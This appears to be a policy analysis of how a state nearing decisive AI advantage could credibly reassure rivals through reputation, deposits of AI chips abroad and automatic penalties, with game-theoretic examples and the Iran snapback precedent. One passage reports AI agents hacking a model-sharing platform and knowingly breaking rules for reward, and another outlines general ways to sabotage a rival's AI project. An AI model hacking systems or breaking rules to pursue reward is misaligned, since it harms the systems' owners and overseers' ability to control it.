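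If the United States is state A, its allies have the most valuable cooperation to withdraw, but Takei's results suggest that they would be inclined to excuse it. Yoder argues that allies will punish a broken assurance only if they disapprove of the breach, matter to the state responsible and have a realistic alternative to its protection. Allies that also feared B might welcome its defeat. But watching a dominant state subjugate one country might make them wonder whether they would be next, which is a stronger motive to punish than anything in Takei's scenario.

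The history of Libya suggests how limited such penalties can be. Before Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he asked more than once for a promise that Washington would not try to overthrow him, and he got it. Eight years later the United States intervened militarily against his government. Cebul and colleagues say that it arguably broke its word, and cite arguments that American pursuit of regime change has made it harder to stop nuclear programmes in Iran and North Korea. If so, the United States was penalised, but the prospect of this did not prevent the intervention.

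### How dominance weakens the penalty

States usually hold one another to their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. A government that cheats today may need a loan, a military base or a vote from other countries next year. Patell and Guest argue that this might no longer constrain a state with a decisive advantage, because it could manage without other countries' cooperation or compel them to provide it.

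As a rough illustration, suppose good relations with the rest of the world are worth 2 a year to A, and its government looks 30 years ahead. Sacrificing them would mean a loss of 60, enough to deter an aggressive A. If powerful AI let A replace three quarters of what it now gets from other countries, the loss would fall to 15, and exploitation would bring a net gain of 35. B has to judge the penalty by how large it will be once A has powerful AI, so a reputation that A values highly today may not reassure B.

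Patell and Guest do not think the penalty would fall to zero. A state with powerful AI could prosper by outgrowing and out-innovating its rivals while others admired it and traded with it freely. If it crushed a rival instead, it would have to rule people who hated and feared it. Even an aggressive government might count that as a loss, though a government that mainly valued control would not mind it much. They conclude that the remaining penalty is probably too small to make a pledge credible by itself.

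A's reputation could still reduce the deposit that A needs. Penalties for the same act add up, so if a dominant A would lose 15 from a ruined reputation, a deposit of 35 would bring the total penalty to 50. With the smaller deposit, A would also lose less if B attacked anyway, 45 instead of 60. The deposit would then be worth making as long as it cut the chance of an otherwise certain attack to below 22 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a deposit of 50. But B would have to agree that A's reputation was worth 15 to whoever governed A by then, and a cautious B might count it as nothing and ask for the full 50.

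## How much reassurance a rival needs

State B needs only enough confidence in A's restraint to find waiting no worse than attacking, not proof. The 90 per cent threshold in the standard example assumes that A is certain to gain a decisive advantage if B waits, that an attack is certain to prevent this, and that exploitation is ten times as bad for B as war. If B doubts any of these, less confidence may be enough.

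### When waiting is better than attacking

Let q be the chance, in B's estimation, that the advantage materialises if B waits, and π the chance that A is restrained. B suffers only if A both gains the advantage and exploits it, so it waits if

q(1 − π)V_B ≤ c.

This condition extends the model of Patell and Guest, who treat the advantage as certain. They note, though, that rivals may doubt whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States is on course to gain one, and that these doubts reduce the reassurance the United States has to provide.

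A second extension allows for an attack that fails. Suppose an attack stops A's project with probability s and otherwise changes nothing. B then bears the cost of war and may still face exploitation, so it waits if

qs(1 − π)V_B ≤ c.

The product qs(1 − π) is the chance that an attack would save B from exploitation that would otherwise have happened. B attacks only if this chance exceeds c/V_B, which is 0.1 in the standard example. The table shows how confident B must be of A's restraint before it waits:

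| Chance of the advantage, q | Attack always works | Attack works half the time | Attack works one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that B waits even if it is sure that A is aggressive.

A failed attack might also make a restrained government aggressive. If it did so half the time, the threshold for q = 1 and s = 0.5 would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53.

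How bad war is compared with exploitation matters just as much. If war were half as bad for B as exploitation, B would wait at π = 0.5 even if both the advantage and the success of an attack were certain. If war were as bad as exploitation, as a nuclear war arguably would be, B would never have a reason to start one. A war one tenth as bad as exploitation is more like a limited exchange of strikes than a nuclear war.

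### The risk that A loses control of its AI

Promises of restraint do not cover every danger that A's project poses to B. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival's AI threatens other states' survival whether the rival controls it or loses control of it. If A loses control of its AI, its intentions make no difference.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers. If a catastrophe were as bad for B as exploitation, B's expected loss from waiting would be 15 even if B were certain of A's restraint, compared with a loss of only 10 from war.

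That comparison exaggerates the case for attacking, because an attack might not remove the risk. Other developers could continue, and B might be running a dangerous project of its own. But the comparison still implies that B will want evidence that A can control its systems, as well as evidence of A's intentions. Recent events give B some reason to worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

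Loss of control would harm A too, so A has a selfish reason for caution. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause can serve both states' interests if the states consider this harm large enough. A smaller harm is enough if the winner's advantage is smaller, and their measure of that advantage includes the winner's hostility to the loser. A credible commitment of restraint might therefore make a pause easier to agree on, because losing the race would be less frightening.

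### Sabotage as an alternative to war

B also has options short of war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these already produce a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. In the AI version, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

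Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly drastic ways to sabotage a rival's AI project. Spies find out what to target, and then insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missile strikes on data centres are a further step, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that state A could protect itself by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

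Cheap sabotage makes B harder to reassure completely. Suppose q is 0.5, sabotage costs B 1 and stops A's project 20 per cent of the time, and war costs B 10 and stops it 60 per cent of the time. B's best choice then depends on its confidence in A:

- If π is below 0.55, B goes to war.
- If π is between 0.55 and 0.9, B prefers sabotage.
- If π is above 0.9, B does neither.

Measures that raised B's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 would prevent a war but not stop the sabotage. A might reasonably accept that result, but it would have to tolerate some sabotage without treating it as the start of a war.

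Threatening to retaliate for sabotage can backfire. If such threats raised the loss B expects from sabotage from 1 to 3, B would stop sabotaging A once π reached 0.7 instead of 0.9. But B would also go to war whenever π was below 0.65, because sabotage would be a less attractive alternative.

Several analysts doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) adds that it is hard to forbid a capability nobody can yet describe. A successful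 training run also need not mark the moment of danger, because building an advanced system is different from putting it to effective military use.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers how the United States could exploit the lack of a clear threshold by expanding its computing capacity in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke China. But an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is probably more careful as a result.

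Even if the threat of sabotage deters, it doesn't fully replace reassurance. Lonergan notes that a deterrent threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it punishment. The United States would have little reason to slow down if it expected China to sabotage its data centres anyway, or to use the delay to overtake it. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

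A could instead try to make attacks less effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race. In the formula, resilience lowers s, which reduces the reassurance B needs. But if B can see that A's data centres will be safe from attack in three years, it has a reason to strike before then. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore favour agreements not to fortify data centres at all.

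### Whether a decisive advantage is possible and would last

Estimates of q depend heavily on nuclear weapons. A state that still expects unacceptable retaliation does not have a decisive advantage, however good its AI is. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that being the only state with powerful AI is unlikely to remove the threat of retaliation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon argued in a 2025 essay that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

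As examples of the difficulty, Delaney notes that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off any network that hackers could reach. Swarms of tiny drones might block missile launchers with small explosions but would be unlikely to stop every launcher, and dozens of warheads could survive. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares humans speculating about superintelligent weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason to distrust confident estimates, including those close to zero.

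An advantage might also be short-lived. B could steal the trained model or develop a similar one soon afterwards, although Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same models. Anthropic's chief executive estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. But counting months could understate the gap once AI systems do most AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that full automation might speed up progress tenfold. A nine-month lead would then amount to seven and a half years of progress at the earlier pace, if the follower had not automated its own research.

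This possibility is less remote than it was in early 2025. AI coding agents are now crucial to building AI, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, describes this as arguably an early stage of such a feedback loop. B therefore has less reason to set q close to zero, even if it still thinks its nuclear deterrent would survive.

A temporary advantage makes B's problem easier in one respect because, as Patell and Guest observe, A's commitment of restraint has to last only until B catches up or gains some other source of strength. But an aggressive A that expects to lose its lead has a reason to use it quickly. In the tied-hands game, the penalty needed to deter such an A rises from V_D to V_D + r, where r is its fear of being overtaken.

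Even a state with a lasting advantage could suffer significant losses by exploiting it. Delaney distinguishes the ability to defeat any rival from the ability to do so with negligible losses. A state that could subjugate China might still lose trade and divert resources from very rapid economic growth, and would risk losing some of its cities if any Chinese warheads survived. In the model, these losses and risks lower V_D. They might also lead some governments that B would classify as aggressive to hold back without any formal commitment.

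### How likely a preventive attack is

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Burdette, Mueller and colleagues list preventive war as one of the six. According to a summary by RAND, the research institute where they work, they think AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further.

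*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the conditions that push states towards preventive attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

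State A might have no wish to conquer B and still want to bomb B's data centres to keep its lead. If A pledged only to respect B's survival, B could still fear strikes on its AI industry. To reassure B, A would probably have to say whether it reserved the right to make such strikes.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND essay collection, the AI policy researcher Brundage argues that the usual reasons for doubting that states would start a preventive war are weaker for AI. The superpowers took many years to develop the ideas, military contacts and confidence-building measures that made the Cold War fairly stable. But AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might strike on incomplete information.

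*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes a position between these. It argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. War would become more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could trigger it.

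Delaney offers some rough numbers for a case in which the United States leads:

- There is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power.
- If so, there is about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both happen, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

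Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that mutual sabotage will restrain the United States. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious attacks and a 17 per cent chance that such attacks occur and the United States does not back down. Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, so these numbers contradict the RAND researchers less than they seem to. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and China's expectation of losing its power is not the same as q.

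If the more optimistic analysts are right, B is below the threshold for attack most of the time. Reassurance would then mainly provide a margin of safety for when B's estimate of q jumps. Suppose s and π are both 0.5 and q is 0.2, so the chance that an attack would save B from exploitation is 0.05. If an intelligence report raised q to 0.6, that chance would rise to 0.15 and B would attack. If A had already raised π to 0.7, the chance would rise only to 0.09 and B would still wait. A would have little time to build trust after the report arrived.

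### When A's government might change

Even if B were certain of A's present intentions, those intentions could change. Patell and Guest model this type shift problem by supposing that a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. B's expected loss from waiting is then pV_B, so B waits only if p is at most c/V_B, which is 0.1 in the standard example.

A total risk of 10 per cent over a four-year presidential term works out at about 2.6 per cent a year. If B had to rely on A's restraint for ten years, the limit would be about 1 per cent a year. Any doubt about the present government counts towards the same 10 per cent, so if B is 95 per cent sure of A's restraint today, the later risk can be only about 5 per cent in total.

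Much of this risk comes at elections. For the total risk to stay within 10 per cent over two presidential elections, B would have to believe that each had at most about a 5 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government. The American presidency changed parties at all three elections from 2016 to 2024, so a rival has little reason to assume that policy will stay the same. If q is only 0.2, B can tolerate a total risk of 50 per cent, or about 16 per cent a year over one term.

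B may also be able to wait and see. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that A turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, but B would notice in three cases out of four and could still attack successfully, losing 10. B's expected loss from waiting is then 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.5, which is less than it would lose by attacking now. If B could not respond later, its expected loss from waiting would be 20. Regular diplomacy helps because, as Patell and Guest note, it renews assurances and gives evidence about whether A's aims are changing. A sudden breakthrough, or a government skilled at hiding its intentions, would remove much of this benefit.

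Patell and Guest use their limit on p to argue that changes of government can undermine a tied-hands commitment. In calculating it, they assume that a government will exploit the advantage once it turns aggressive. But the peaceful equilibrium in their tied-hands game requires a penalty m of at least V_D, and a penalty that large also deters an aggressive A. B would therefore lose nothing from a change of government, however large p was.

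The calculation also assumes that the pledge makes B certain of A's restraint. In this equilibrium both types make the pledge, so B can't be certain from the pledge alone. The limit of 0.1 applies better to evidence about intentions, such as a leader's record or a signal that only a restrained government would send. Such evidence can go out of date when the government changes, but a sufficient penalty still applies to the new government.

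A new government can still break the commitment if it values dominance at more than m, or if the penalty has shrunk by the time it can exploit the advantage. Patell and Guest mention that one could model this problem by letting A's incentives vary at random, as in this simple example. Suppose B is sure that A will gain the advantage but doesn't know who will then govern A. There is a 60 per cent chance of a government that would gain nothing from exploitation, a 25 per cent chance of one that would gain 50, a 10 per cent chance of one that would gain 80 and a 5 per cent chance of one that would gain 150.

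| Penalty once A is dominant | Chance that A exploits | B's expected loss from waiting | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40 | Attack |
| 40 | 40% | 40 | Attack |
| 50 | 15% | 15 | Attack |
| 80 | 5% | 5 | Wait |

A penalty of 50, which is enough in the standard example, fails here because some possible governments value dominance at more than 50. A penalty of 80 keeps the peace even though it would not deter the most extreme government. If powerful AI then made A so rich that the penalty hurt only half as much, it would have the effect of a penalty of 40 and deter nobody. B therefore needs to estimate how much the most ambitious plausible leaders would value dominance and how much the penalty would still hurt them. Institutions that outlast leaders could help by keeping the penalty in force.

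### When modest measures could be enough

Patell and Guest think no single near-term measure would reassure a rival, but several together might. Suppose q is 0.5, an attack would work 70 per cent of the time, and B puts π at 0.6. The chance that an attack would save B from exploitation is 0.14, so B attacks. A has two modest measures available. Diplomacy would raise π to 0.65, and a mild penalty would deter a quarter of aggressive governments.

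| Measures | Chance that an attack would save B | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | Attack |
| Diplomacy | 0.123 | Attack |
| Mild penalty | 0.105 | Attack |
| Both | 0.092 | Wait |

Neither measure is enough alone, but together they bring the chance just below B's threshold of 0.1, because it was already close. If the advantage and the success of an attack were both certain, the same two measures would leave the chance at 0.26, and A would have to deter more than 70 per cent of aggressive governments instead of a quarter.

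The calculation also assumes that the measures work independently. If one act of Congress could cancel an oversight committee, a reporting rule and a public pledge, B has reason to count the three as little more than one safeguard.

A package that works today may also become too weak as A's project advances. If q rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the chance would increase from 0.092 to 0.147 and B would attack despite both measures. A would have to strengthen its commitments before B noticed the progress, when A's own government might see less and less need to make them.

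## Deposits and automatic penalties

A deposit lets A commit itself while it still fears an attack, and gives someone else control of the penalty once that fear has gone. Lawyers call this an escrow. An independent third party holds an asset and releases it under rules that both sides agreed to beforehand. In the standard example, the deposit must be worth at least 50 to A.

The idea is much older than AI. Rulers used to send their sons to live at a rival's court as security for a treaty. Schelling described the nuclear balance of terror as a modern exchange of hostages, since each side's population lives within reach of the other's missiles. Patell and Guest quote Schelling's remark that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

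Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business. Companies make their promises believable through irreversible, specialised investments. For example, a buyer that pays for machinery useful only for its own orders loses money if it abandons the deal. Williamson also noted that the holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it, so a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the less beautiful one.

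A survey of later research, *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, explains the logic with the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. If the second player first hands over a deposit that they would lose by abusing the trust, trusting becomes safe and both can gain. B's choice between attacking and waiting has the same structure, except that a state with a decisive AI advantage might be able to take its deposit back by force, which the second player in the Trust Game cannot do.

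### Terms of the deposit

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit money, other assets or computing power. Whatever A deposits, it needs a holder that would punish it for a breach but wouldn't confiscate the deposit on B's word alone.

The parties also have to define a breach. The holder can see a missile strike but may never learn of a private ultimatum, which might be all a state with a decisive advantage needs. A rule that covers only armed attack lets A blackmail B without losing anything, while one that covers all coercion lets B allege a breach in every trade dispute. B would have more reason to allege breaches if it received the forfeited assets, so it is safer for the holder to destroy them. B gives up little by agreeing to their destruction, because compensation would be no use to it if it had lost its independence.

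The holder's own incentives are a more serious problem. Once A has subdued B, punishing A would gain the holder nothing and make an enemy of the strongest state in the world. The holder would probably prefer to return the deposit and ask for good terms. If A foresees this, the deposit doesn't deter it. The holder therefore needs to commit itself too, for example through standing orders that its staff will carry out without further government approval, or equipment that destroys the deposit automatically.

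### AI chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal is for the United States to deposit AI chips. It would house a large number of them in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run AI models. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Since the United States could use the chips throughout, it could leave them on deposit indefinitely.

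Checking that the deposit is in place looks fairly easy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves a site. It rates both measures as highly feasible within one or two years. Checking that A has no large reserve of chips elsewhere is much harder.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the United States held about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025. Applying that share to the world total gives a rough US figure of 12.8 million H100-equivalents. According to *An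 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, or about $31,000 each.

| Share of US computing power abroad | H100-equivalents | Cost at mid-2025 prices | Share after one year without additions | Time to regrow the loss after seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2.6 million | $80 billion | 6% | 10 weeks |
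| One third | 4.3 million | $134 billion | 10% | 4 months |
| One half | 6.4 million | $200 billion | 15% | 7 months |

The last two columns are calculated as if American capacity grows as fast as the world's. The costs exclude buildings and power supplies, but they may overstate the cost of the chips, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

The smallest deposit in the table, $80 billion, is modest for this industry. It equals about a month of capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI reports is approaching $1 trillion a year. The deposit would also shrink quickly as a share of US computing power. To keep a fifth of that power abroad for a year, the United States would have to add 5.9 million H100-equivalents to the original 2.6 million.

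The required share depends on what the chips would be worth to A at the time of a breach. If all its computing power would be worth 100 to A, half of it must be abroad to make a deposit of 50. A smaller share is enough if A also needs the chips to subdue B. Suppose losing a third of all its chips lowers A's gain from exploitation by a third, from 50 to 33. A would then forfeit 33 to gain 33, so it would have no reason to go ahead. But the smaller share is enough only if the host acts early in the campaign. A could also shift the relevant work to its chips at home before it attacked.

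The regrowth times suggest that a seizure would do only short-lived harm. Losing half its chips would set the United States back about seven months of growth, perhaps as much as its whole lead over China. Recovery would take longer if new chips stopped arriving. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so A could not count on replacing its chips quickly if a war closed TSMC's factories.

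The chips may also belong to private companies rather than the government. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the deposit consisted of their chips, their shareholders would bear much of the financial loss, and a president who valued dominance might not mind. The penalty would affect the government more directly if its armed forces relied on the chips or if it had promised to compensate the owners.

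### Who controls an overseas data centre

American companies already run data centres abroad, but these are poor substitutes for a deposit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many systems remotely, so a system's location does not determine who uses it. The host also has only partial control. Its police can enter the building and cut the power, but the company holds the passwords and encryption keys, and the company's own government can give it orders and decide whether the host may buy the next generation of chips.

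The United States has tried to use export policy to keep this balance in its favour. A rule summarised by molodetz.nl would have required companies from the most trusted countries to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle tier. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect. An escrow would instead have to put a large share of computing power where the United States could not protect or recover it.

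In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the export of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the Gulf. Even if each were equivalent to five H100s, they would make up less than 3 per cent of the American total estimated above. A Gulf government that relied on the United States for weapons and future chips would also hesitate to seize them. A country without such ties could act more independently, but would probably be less able to defend the site.

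A would also worry about theft. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and that reaching that standard will take years of sustained work. If A trained its best models on deposited chips, B's spies might copy them. B could find this reassuring, since it would narrow the gap between them, but A would risk its lead as well as its hardware.

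One partial remedy is encryption that needs several keys. Harack and colleagues describe data centres whose equipment encrypts all outgoing data using one key from each side, so that neither can read a copy alone. They mention a variant in which neutral parties also hold keys. In an escrow, a neutral key-holder could punish A within seconds by refusing to use its key. The site's future output would then be unreadable, and nobody would have to seize the building.

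Harack and colleagues propose a more limited use for a data centre on neutral territory. A state would do its main computing at home, and the neutral site would check samples or records of that work and then delete the sensitive data. They count it as an advantage that the state keeps control of its own hardware, but a deposit would require the state to give up that control.

### Waiting, growth and recovery by force

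If A gets its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive A can wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest see depositing chips indefinitely as one solution. Another is to return the assets only long after A reaches some AI milestone, which would give B time to negotiate or catch up.

A deposit that only postpones the danger can still help if the delay is long enough. Suppose the deposit reliably deters A for five years after it becomes dominant, and B has a 20 per cent chance each year of catching up for good. The chance that A is still ahead when it recovers the deposit is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. B's expected loss from facing an aggressive A falls from 100 to 33, so B will wait if it is 70 per cent sure of A's restraint, instead of 90 per cent. With a ten-year delay, it needs to be only 7 per cent sure. These figures depend heavily on B being able to catch up, which is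 least likely if A's AI has begun to speed up its own development. The parties would also have to agree on when A reached the milestone, which A might hide.

Economic growth could also weaken a deposit's deterrent effect. A deposit worth 10 per cent of A's yearly output would be worth only 0.3 per cent of it after the economy had doubled five times. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that powerful AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Royal hostages were similar, because no amount of wealth could replace a particular son. But a government ready to destroy another state seems very unlikely to hold back for fear of losing artefacts such as its own founding documents.

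They also suggest enlarging the deposit as A's economy grows. As with any instalment plan, an aggressive A could stop paying once it was dominant. B could at least treat a missed payment as a warning, which is useful if B can still respond. Most of the payments should therefore come before A becomes dominant, even though that is when A can least afford them.

A dominant state might also take the deposit back. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the holder could destroy it as soon as it noticed A attacking B, so A would have to strike both at once, which is harder than striking B alone. But a state that can find and disable a nuclear arsenal could probably also seize the few warehouses holding the deposit.

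Spreading the chips among several countries deters A more effectively if the sites are linked, so that an alarm at one leads all of them to destroy their chips. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of capturing each site intact. If the sites are not linked, A expects to lose a fifth of the deposit however many sites there are, so the deposit has to be worth 250 to deter it, instead of the 50 that would be enough if A were certain to lose it all. With five linked sites, A keeps the deposit only if it captures every one intact, which happens about a third of the time if the attempts are independent, so a deposit of about 75 is enough. But linking the sites also means that one guard's mistake could destroy all the chips.

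### Penalties without a holder

Automatic degradation removes the human holder. If sensors detected that A had carried out a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, a mechanism would lock or damage some of A's key assets. Patell and Guest mention AI systems, weapons and financial infrastructure as candidates. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. They describe the arrangement as an escrow in which the mechanism is the third party, so a victorious A would have no one to bargain with.

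A crude version of such a penalty, triggered manually, may already exist. In 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to critical American infrastructure in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon. Patell and Guest note that such access might allow China to shut down American assets during a conflict. Unlike an agreed mechanism, this threat depends on the United States failing to find and remove the intruders.

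The trigger is the weakest part of the design because both sides have reasons to manipulate it. A would want to attack without setting it off, and B might fake an attack to cripple A. Patell and Guest think forging a properly authenticated message may be harder than jamming one. With physical sensors, such as radar or seismic detectors, producing a false signal may be easier than hiding a real attack completely. A trigger that responds only to a first strike also leaves coercion by threat unpunished.

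False alarms would also happen without deception. With a penalty of 50 and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, A would lose an expected 4.8 over ten years even if it showed restraint. At 3 per cent a year, the expected loss would be about 13, which is worse than war. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would cut a 1 per cent risk to 0.01 per cent. But if each sensor detects 90 per cent of real attacks, both will detect only 81 per cent, and the penalty would have to rise from about 56 to 62 to deter equally well.

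The problem is worse if the locks are on individual chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that even rare false alerts could disrupt clusters of thousands of chips. If each chip had one false alert in a thousand years, a site with 100,000 chips would have about two a week. A lock on a whole site would be easier to manage, but each error would do far more damage.

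The designers also have to choose how long the penalty lasts. If a group of data centres is worth 10 a year to A, A loses about 50 when they are locked for five years. A can recover from a false alarm more easily if the data centres are temporarily locked than if they are destroyed. But a lock also gives A time to break it, possibly with the help of powerful AI. Permanent damage is a stronger deterrent, so A would demand much better evidence before agreeing to it.

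Patell and Guest see problems both with giving someone the power to cancel a false alarm and with giving it to no one. If A were dominant, it might pressure or capture whoever held that power, but without it one faulty sensor could disable a country's defences during a crisis.

Even a perfect trigger would not stop A from building new AI systems or weapons outside the scheme. As with scrapped missiles, the deterrent effect then depends on the cost of replacement. If A can secretly duplicate assets worth 50 for 12, locking them deters it no more than a penalty of 12 would. Patell and Guest note that having to pay for duplicates would still discourage A somewhat. More speculatively, they suggest that building unconstrained systems could itself trigger the penalty. Inspectors would then have to detect secret construction as well as an attack, and a mistake about either would be expensive.

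### The Iran deal's snapback clause

Patell and Guest's precedent for an automatic penalty comes from diplomacy. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and provided for the end of earlier UN sanctions. It also contained a "snapback" clause to bring them back. The full text, in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), lays down these steps:

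1. Any participant in the deal that believes another is guilty of "significant non-performance" can notify the Security Council.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council doesn't adopt such a resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.
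4. The state that complained can stop the process by reporting that the issue has been resolved.

Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, but under this procedure any of them could veto continued sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no. The resolution also protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before a snapback, if the contracts complied with the deal. A lock on data centres would need similar protection for hospitals or businesses that used them, and A might use that protection to hide military work.

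France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to nuclear inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, continuing the relief needed nine votes in the Council, but only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran*. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, described in Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

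The clause worked legally as its drafters intended, letting the states that wanted to punish Iran restore sanctions over the opposition of Russia and China. Those states could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions, however, and both countries deny that the snapback was valid. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for the experts meant to monitor the sanctions, after rejecting all eight candidates for the panel. The committee that oversees the sanctions still had no chair and could not work. France has said it will look for ways to enforce the sanctions, and The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions one option, a monitoring team run by Western governments.

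The Europeans invoked the snapback clause in Resolution 2231 seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025. After that date they could no longer have used it. An escrow holder whose right to seize A's assets was about to end would also have to use that right or lose it, and might act on weaker evidence than it would have accepted a year earlier.

The snapback clause did nothing to hold the United States to the Iran nuclear deal. Any participant could complain about any other, but the only automatic penalty was the return of UN sanctions on Iran. When the United States left in 2018, Iran could have complained to the Security Council, but that could only have brought back the sanctions on Iran itself. Its practical remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, which later gave the Europeans their grounds for a snapback.

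Leaving did set the United States back, but only temporarily. When it tried to use the clause against Iran in 2020, thirteen members of the Council rejected its notification, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. Three American allies brought the sanctions back in 2025, after the United States had joined Israel in bombing Iran's nuclear sites that June. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia and China held the American withdrawal against the United States, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, but they had no agreed penalty to invoke.

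This imbalance follows from the bargaining in 2015. Iran was under sanctions and, in return for relief, accepted a clause that could restore them. The United States, which submitted the resolution, needed the deal less and put up no deposit. An AI agreement would have to put the stronger state, A, in Iran's position, so that the penalty fell on A. A would have reason to accept this only while it feared an attack enough to make the deposit worthwhile, so B would have to negotiate before A became dominant.

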